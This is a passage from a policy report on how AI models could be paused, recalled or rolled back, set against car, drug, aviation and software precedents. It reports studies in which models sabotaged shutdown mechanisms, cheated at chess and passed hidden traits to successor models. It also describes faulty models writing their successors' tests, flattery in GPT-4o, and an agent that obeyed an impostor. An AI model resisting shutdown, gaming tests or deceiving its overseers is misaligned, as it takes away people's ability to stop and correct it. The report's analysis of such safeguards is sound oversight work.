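People would then have to work without the newer models. If each engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, Claude's share is 6.4 times what an engineer merged in 2024. An engineer working at the 2024 pace would need 384 working days to replace 60 working days of Claude's share. This is an extreme case, because staff could keep much of the code after reviewing it, and a trusted older model could help rewrite the rest.

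Even a short period without AI may be difficult. In February, METR (2026) reported that significantly more developers were declining to take part in a productivity study because they did not want to work without AI. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that many of the 132 Anthropic engineers surveyed in 2025 worried about losing deeper coding skills. Neither result proves that people can no longer do the work themselves, but a company could test this by rehearsing a rollback.

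### The 14-day waiting period

Amodei has proposed a delay between finishing a model and using it to improve the next one. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making future models more capable. He wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic may also lengthen its own wait.

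In an invented example, a company finishes a model with a hidden fault on day 0. It starts a new generation every 60 days, using the latest model to help. By the time it discovers the fault on day 180, it has started three new generations, on days 60, 120 and 180.

If a 14-day wait lengthens the interval to 74 days, new generations start on days 74 and 148, which leaves two. A 90-day wait lengthens the interval to 150 days and leaves one. The number of later generations is

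180 ÷ (normal interval + wait), rounded down.

| Wait | Later generations by day 180, normal interval of 60 days | Later generations by day 180, normal interval of 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 9 |
| 14 days | 2 | 5 |
| 60 days | 1 | 2 |
| 90 days | 1 | 1 |

The choice of dates makes the 14-day wait look more effective than it is. If the company had found the fault on day 179, two later generations would have begun with or without the 14-day wait. Without rounding, the 14-day wait reduces the number of later generations by 19%, the 60-day wait by 50% and the 90-day wait by 60%. The wait would have to exceed 120 days for no new generation to start by day 180.

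A 60-day interval may be realistic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August to September, and one in September to October. They may not all have been new generations as the example uses the term, since a company can train several models from one base.

The last column of the table shows why a wait matters more as development speeds up. The interval cannot be shorter than the wait, however fast the work becomes. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei compares the measure to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

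### How a company could weaken the wait

The example assumes that the wait delays the next generation by the same number of days. But Anthropic's rule applies only to the new model, so staff can continue their research with the previous one. If the next generation still started on day 60, a 14-day wait would only cut the faulty model's contribution to the preparations from 60 days to 46, and a wait of 60 days or more would keep it out altogether.

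Freedom Bunker reports that the rule also exempts safety work. This lets researchers immediately use their best model to look for faults. But during the wait, a faulty model could write a test or monitoring program that the company later uses on its successor. Anthropic would reduce this risk by requiring people or an older model to check such work.

A law would also have to define which models must wait. Amodei's proposal covers those with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might release a series of small updates and argue that none qualifies. An outside agency could prevent this by measuring the combined improvement since the last model that had to wait.

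A wait is most useful if staff find the fault before it ends. Suppose the chance of finding it is the same every day and the average time to find it is 180 days. The chance of finding it during a wait of *W* days is then

1 − e^(−W/180).

This gives 7% for 14 days, 28% for 60 and 39% for 90. The real chance in the first two weeks may be higher, because companies can concentrate their tests then. OpenAI identified GPT-4o's flattery within four days of starting to release the update, but it had complaints from users.

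In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) objects that a 14-day wait would gain too little time. If only six more generations separate today's models from an AI that nobody can stop, one wait per generation would add 84 days in total. By the same calculation, the legal minimum that Amodei wants would add 360 to 540 days. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop development altogether, without waiting for its competitors.

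According to The Straits Times, Amodei argued in his essay that even a short delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. Anthropic's wait does this, and it gives the company practice in keeping a new model out of its research. But the wait is too short to catch faults that take months to find, and his proposed legal minimum would be much more useful for those.

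### Whether later generations would correct the fault

Developers may remove a fault without knowing where it came from. They test each generation again, often with better methods, and users may notice a problem that earlier tests missed. An engineer can correct faulty code no matter who wrote it. If developers pretrain a new model from scratch, the shared-base condition no longer holds.

Traits may also weaken as they pass from model to model. In the chess experiment, the teacher tried to cheat in every game, compared with 10.9% for the original model, and the student kept about 53% of that difference. If each later student kept the same share of its own teacher's difference from the original model, the third student would try to cheat in about 24% of games. The researchers did not test such a chain, so this is only an illustration.

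Researchers are also developing ways to detect and remove these traits. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a method that identifies a hidden trait from changes in a student model's weights, without access to the training data. It also cites a study in which researchers mostly prevented the transfer by excluding a small number of revealing tokens from training.

People still control much of the work, so they have chances to notice mistakes. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, not by contributing fully autonomously. McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training.

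But a fault may not fade if training rewards it. Reinforcement learning could strengthen a tendency to cheat if cheating raises the model's score, just as OpenAI probably strengthened flattery by rewarding answers that users liked. The fault could then grow with each generation.

The fault may also change and become harder to recognise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that students sometimes develop preferences similar but not identical to the teacher's. Staff who tested a successor only for the original fault could therefore miss a related one. A fault that appears only in unusual conditions, like the French answers to prompts with female names, would be even harder to find.

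Inherited tests are the most serious obstacle to correction. If a faulty model helped write the tests for its successors, each generation could pass for the same wrong reason, and the record of passes would make the company more confident. To guard against this, people could write some of the tests without AI and make sure no model could access them. They would need to update these tests as models improved, which would take more work as new generations arrived faster.

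## Where the comparisons with cars, medicines and software hold and fail

Comparing AI models with cars, medicines and software is useful for some faults and misleading for others. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* treats the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models as a recall. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the government was considering releasing advanced models only once they were "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug", according to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*. Engineers at AI companies use the software terms "rollback" and "canary". Unlike AI models, cars and medicines don't help to build their successors, so recall law has no procedure for a fault that passes from one product to the next.

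### What counts as a defect

Car law's definition of a safety defect comes closest to one that would work for AI, because it is based on the danger the defect creates. A model that behaves exactly as its developer trained it may still be dangerous.

A car has one main use, so engineers can ask whether a sticking accelerator makes driving more dangerous. But when a language model finds a weakness in a program, the person who asked may want to repair the program or break into it. Anthropic and the US government disagreed about this in June 2026, when Anthropic described the answers that had alarmed officials as routine defensive work. After the models returned, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that "no one knows what made them too dangerous to release", or what would make them safe enough.

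European courts will soon have to decide what a defective AI model is. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims can claim compensation without proving that the maker was at fault, but they must still prove that the product was defective. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that proving a defect will be difficult for complex systems that adapt.

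Stopping rules in medicine depend on an agreed outcome, such as deaths. Model evaluations often lack one. Suppose a company plans to roll back an update if more than 5% of its answers are flattering, and two reviewers read the same 1,000 answers. One marks 40 as flattering and the other marks 70, because they disagree about what counts as flattery. The update passes on the first count and fails on the second. Companies also accept different levels of risk, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved the problem of making their criteria consistent enough for outsiders to compare.

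Stopping rules suit AI faults that people can count without much argument, such as an agent reaching the internet from a closed test environment. For other faults, the vaccine trials of 2020 are a better guide. AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson each paused a trial after a participant fell ill, before anyone knew whether the vaccine had caused the illness. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the doctor running the study reports the illness to the company, which informs the regulator and an independent safety board. Either the company or the board can pause the trial. The board then investigates and recommends whether to restart, and regulators review its advice. An AI developer could likewise pause after a single unexplained event, without setting a limit in advance.

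### Who sees a failure first

The developer of a hosted model has records of its use, as does a company that runs ordinary software on its own servers. A canary release therefore reveals frequent faults in a model but misses rare or delayed ones, as it does with other software.

Small trials also may not limit the damage AI agents can do. A shop that sends only 5% of its orders through a new program limits its losses if the program is faulty, because each order is small. But if one agent in a small trial breaks into another company, that break-in could do as much damage as it would if thousands of agents were in use.

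Users may notice a fault before the developer does, and sometimes the first person to notice has never used the model. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face stopped the July break-in without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Unlike a driver whose brakes fail, who knows who made the car, the victim of an AI agent may not know which company to contact.

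Several rules already set deadlines for reporting AI incidents, and some are shorter than the deadline for car makers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the European and state rules in this table.

| Rule | What the company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US vehicle recall law | A safety defect, once the maker has determined that there is one | 5 working days |
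| California's SB 53 | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A safety incident | 72 hours |
| AI Kill Switch Act, still a bill | One of its four kinds of incident | 15 days |

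A short deadline helps only if the company understands what it has seen. General Motors received complaints about stalling cars for years before its engineers connected the stalling to airbag failures. Perez describes a faster case at a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, where staff blamed high-pressure alarms on a familiar problem with condensed liquid, and a toxic release killed four workers.

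Companies may also delay a report because they fear lawsuits. To reduce this fear, the EU code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### Whether the maker can reach every copy

A hosted model is easier to recall than a car because its developer can cut off access directly, while car makers usually have to wait for owners to bring their vehicles in. In June 2026 Anthropic could cut off its two models for everyone, and Perez cites an Axios report that it had 90 minutes to do so.

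An open-weight model is harder to recall than a car or a medicine. Cars have registration numbers and eventually wear out. Medicines come in numbered batches with expiry dates. Nobody keeps a register of downloaded weights, the files do not expire, and anyone who has them can make more copies.

Many AI agents fall between these two cases because several companies each control part of the system and, as Perez notes, none of them can stop the whole system. Car makers also depend on suppliers, as the Takata recalls showed, but the maker of every recalled car still has a duty to provide the remedy.

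European law partly addresses this division. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), authorities may in some circumstances ask other companies to block the API through which people use a system. But the authorities' express duty under the AI Act to respond to serious incidents, for example with a recall, covers only complete systems in high-risk uses. The Act leaves the response to incidents involving the underlying general-purpose model to the European Commission's discretion.

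### Whether the earlier version is safe and available

Restoring an earlier AI model is most like rolling back ordinary software. A developer that has kept the model's weights, settings and serving software can put the model back into service much as Google reinstalls an earlier package.

The comparison with software is weaker on safety. Engineers usually return to a version that worked well the week before, but OpenAI replaced a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with an earlier one that was also sycophantic.

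Medicine sets a stricter standard for a fallback. When Merck withdrew Vioxx, patients could take older painkillers whose risks doctors knew from long use. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* estimates that AI models often "come and go in just 10-15 months". A developer therefore has far less experience to draw on when judging the risks of an older model.

Car makers usually repair a recalled vehicle because they cannot return it to an earlier version. Aviation has a more demanding procedure for repairing a product before it returns to service. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, two days after China did and before investigators had established the cause.

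The FAA set no date for the aircraft's return. It lifted the grounding order in November 2020, after 20 months, once Boeing had changed the software and regulators had reviewed both the software and the new pilot training. Each aircraft still needed a list of corrections before flying again. Perez argues that AI governance has no counterpart to this sequence. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 returned in stages, but nobody had published the conditions for their return.

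### Whether harm stops when the product stops

A recalled car usually does no more harm once its owner stops driving it, and the effects of most medicines wear off after patients stop taking them. Software is closer to AI, because the duplicate charges or unwanted trades made by a faulty update remain after engineers restore the old version. An AI agent can also leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent to other systems.

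Stopping a system can also cause harm. Perez draws on chemical plants, where a sudden shutdown can release the material it was meant to contain, and on railways. On 5 July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes that a running locomotive kept pressurised. Firefighters later shut down that locomotive to put out a fire, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure fell, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Canada responded with new rules on securing unattended trains.

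A developer could make a similar mistake by cutting off an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records, which might leave the records split between two systems. Database engineers avoid this with transactions, groups of changes that either all take effect or all fail. Perez warns that many agents in use lack such safeguards, citing a survey of agent security.

### Whether the product or its users can resist the stop

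Medicine has the closest precedent for users who oppose a stop. In 1988 more than 1,000 patients and activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand access to experimental AIDS treatments. They faced death without the drugs, so their case was much stronger than that of most users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o. Unlike a drug, however, a chatbot can discuss its own withdrawal with the people who depend on it.

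Cars and medicines do not resist a recall by themselves. Perez contrasts AI with Volkswagen's diesel cars, which the company's engineers had programmed to cheat in emissions tests. Courts could punish the people who planned that deception, but a capable AI agent might work around a stop without anyone having planned it.

Experiments have produced this behaviour. Perez reports that Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials in which they gave 13 models tasks to finish and warned them of a shutdown. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Most models became more likely to resist when the researchers moved this instruction into the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over a user's message.

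These situations were artificial, the models may have suspected a test, and nobody knows how often resistance would occur in ordinary use. In another set of tests that used realistic and harmless situations, models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time. This was one of the lowest rates among the kinds of misbehaviour the researchers measured.

Agents can also obey the wrong person. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

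A developer can address both problems by putting the stop outside the model. A model can only ask to send an email or run a command, and a separate program carries out the request. If the developer cancels that program's passwords, the model loses its access no matter what it writes. The developer must also check who is giving the order.

Computer security is a better guide to pausing and reverting AI models than routine software releases are, because defenders expect an opponent who studies their methods. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software that attackers had built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut down the plant.

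### Lessons that carry over

Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213 for analysis. In about 80% of these, nobody stopped the system. Cases of fraud, deepfakes or biased scoring where a stop had been possible mostly lacked clear legal authority to order one, while cases involving vehicles, robots and agents mostly lacked the technical means. The figures are rough, because the models may have misread incidents and companies may have stopped other faulty systems without any public report, but they suggest that no single measure will be enough.

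Reporting deadlines are the easiest measure to transfer to AI, because companies can report an event before anyone agrees whether it was a defect. To avoid the delays seen at General Motors, the deadline should run from the first credible sign of serious harm. A public body could also collect reports from victims and compare them with developers' reports, which would help when a victim does not know whose AI agent caused the damage.

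China has adapted its general emergency system to AI. Its September 2025 guidelines sort AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They cover prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, so they also deal with what happens after a stop. Zhang and colleagues argue that companies' safety frameworks could strengthen prevention and monitoring, since Chinese rules have so far focused more on harmful content and security than on catastrophes.

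The independent monitoring used in drug trials carries over to frontier AI. Brundage (2026) argues that outsiders cannot reliably check leading developers' claims about safety and security. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require large developers to have an independent audit every year, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The largest, roughly five companies, would also have to retain a licensed organisation to assess them continuously. A yearly audit would have come too late for GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI began to correct within days. Continuous assessment is closer to what a trial's safety board does, provided the assessors can see new results without first asking the developer.

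Companies should also rehearse shutdowns, because people may not use a switch even when it works and is nearby. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the foot of an escalator in a Boston-area station. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes, though two accidents cannot prove that the campaign made the difference.

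A rehearsal would also show whether staff know who may give the order. Since 2017, California has required oil refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. An AI company could give its safety testers and the team running its servers the same powers.

Fallbacks agreed with users are useful in all three industries, since a hospital that can switch to another product has less reason to oppose a stop. Developers also have financial reasons to delay one. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could pool their largest losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs. The pool would pay part of the cost when a company had to pull a model, but it would need rules to keep careless companies from relying on everyone else's contributions.

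### The objection that these measures slow useful products

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that cautious regulators cause deaths that nobody blames on them. Its main example is beta blockers, heart drugs that became available in Europe three years before the FDA first approved one in 1968. The FDA did not approve that drug for high blood pressure until 1978, and the essay cites estimates that delays to such drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. It also warns that a delayed AI model could hold back progress throughout the economy, and that large companies could afford an approval process more easily than start-ups and universities could.

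The essay's comparison is misleading where it sets the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug against the 10 to 15 months an AI model typically stays current. The drug figure covers the whole period from discovery to registration, including years of laboratory work and trials as well as the regulator's review. A 30-day review of a model that stays current for a year would use up about 8% of that time, which is a real loss but much shorter than a delay that outlasts the model's useful life.

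Stopping products already in use can also do lasting harm. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government imposed a six-month ban on deepwater drilling. Perez cites a research estimate that drilling permits fell by about 71%, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A judge blocked the ban because officials had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed, but the government soon issued an equivalent ban. A regulator that stopped every frontier model after one company's accident would face the same criticism unless it could show that the other models had the same fault.

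Applying most of the lessons above is less burdensome than requiring approval before release. A reporting deadline need not delay a product, though it takes some staff away from the repair. A company can rehearse a shutdown on part of its service at a quiet hour. Independent monitors may delay a release if they find a problem, as intended, but they also need time to examine a safe model. Fallbacks are probably the most expensive, because customers have to maintain a second system they may never use. It makes sense to require them for hospitals and power companies, but not for people who use a chatbot for minor tasks such as writing invitations.

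Critics and supporters of mandatory testing both cite the events of June 2026. The Cato Institute sees the unexplained treatment of Fable 5 as a warning of what government approval would be like. *Check before launch*, from the centrist think tank Third Way, concludes instead that arbitrary decisions slow innovation and that the country needs a mandatory process that treats companies equally. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, doubts that mandatory vetting would do much for security. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, argue that the administration has no legal authority to impose it, and propose voluntary testing through existing agencies. Voluntary testing avoids the legal problem, but a developer with a worrying model could decline to take part.

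*Certified Safe* (2024) argues that requiring approval before release deserves serious consideration. It notes that the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI, though a regulator can test a device for reading X-rays much more thoroughly than a model with thousands of uses. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes a permit that regulators could suspend after an incident or when a system changes beyond its approved scope. This would suit models that developers update often, because approval would not rest on a single set of tests.

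Brookings' *From bans to recalls* proposes both approval and mandatory recall for AI companion bots, and describes recall as more urgent because many of the bots are already on sale. It argues that a recall power works mainly by making companies more careful, even if regulators seldom use it. Car recalls support this, since carmakers start most of them without being told to, and a note by the law firm Sidley, *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades*, describes recalls ordered by the regulator as extremely rare.

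The threat of a recall works best for hosted models, because the developer can carry one out. It does little once people have downloaded a model's weights, or if the first failure could be catastrophic. Approval before release is therefore most useful in those two cases, but start-ups and universities publish many of the open-weight models and could least afford it. Exempting small developers would spare them the cost, but a dangerous model from a small developer would be as hard to recall as one from a large company.
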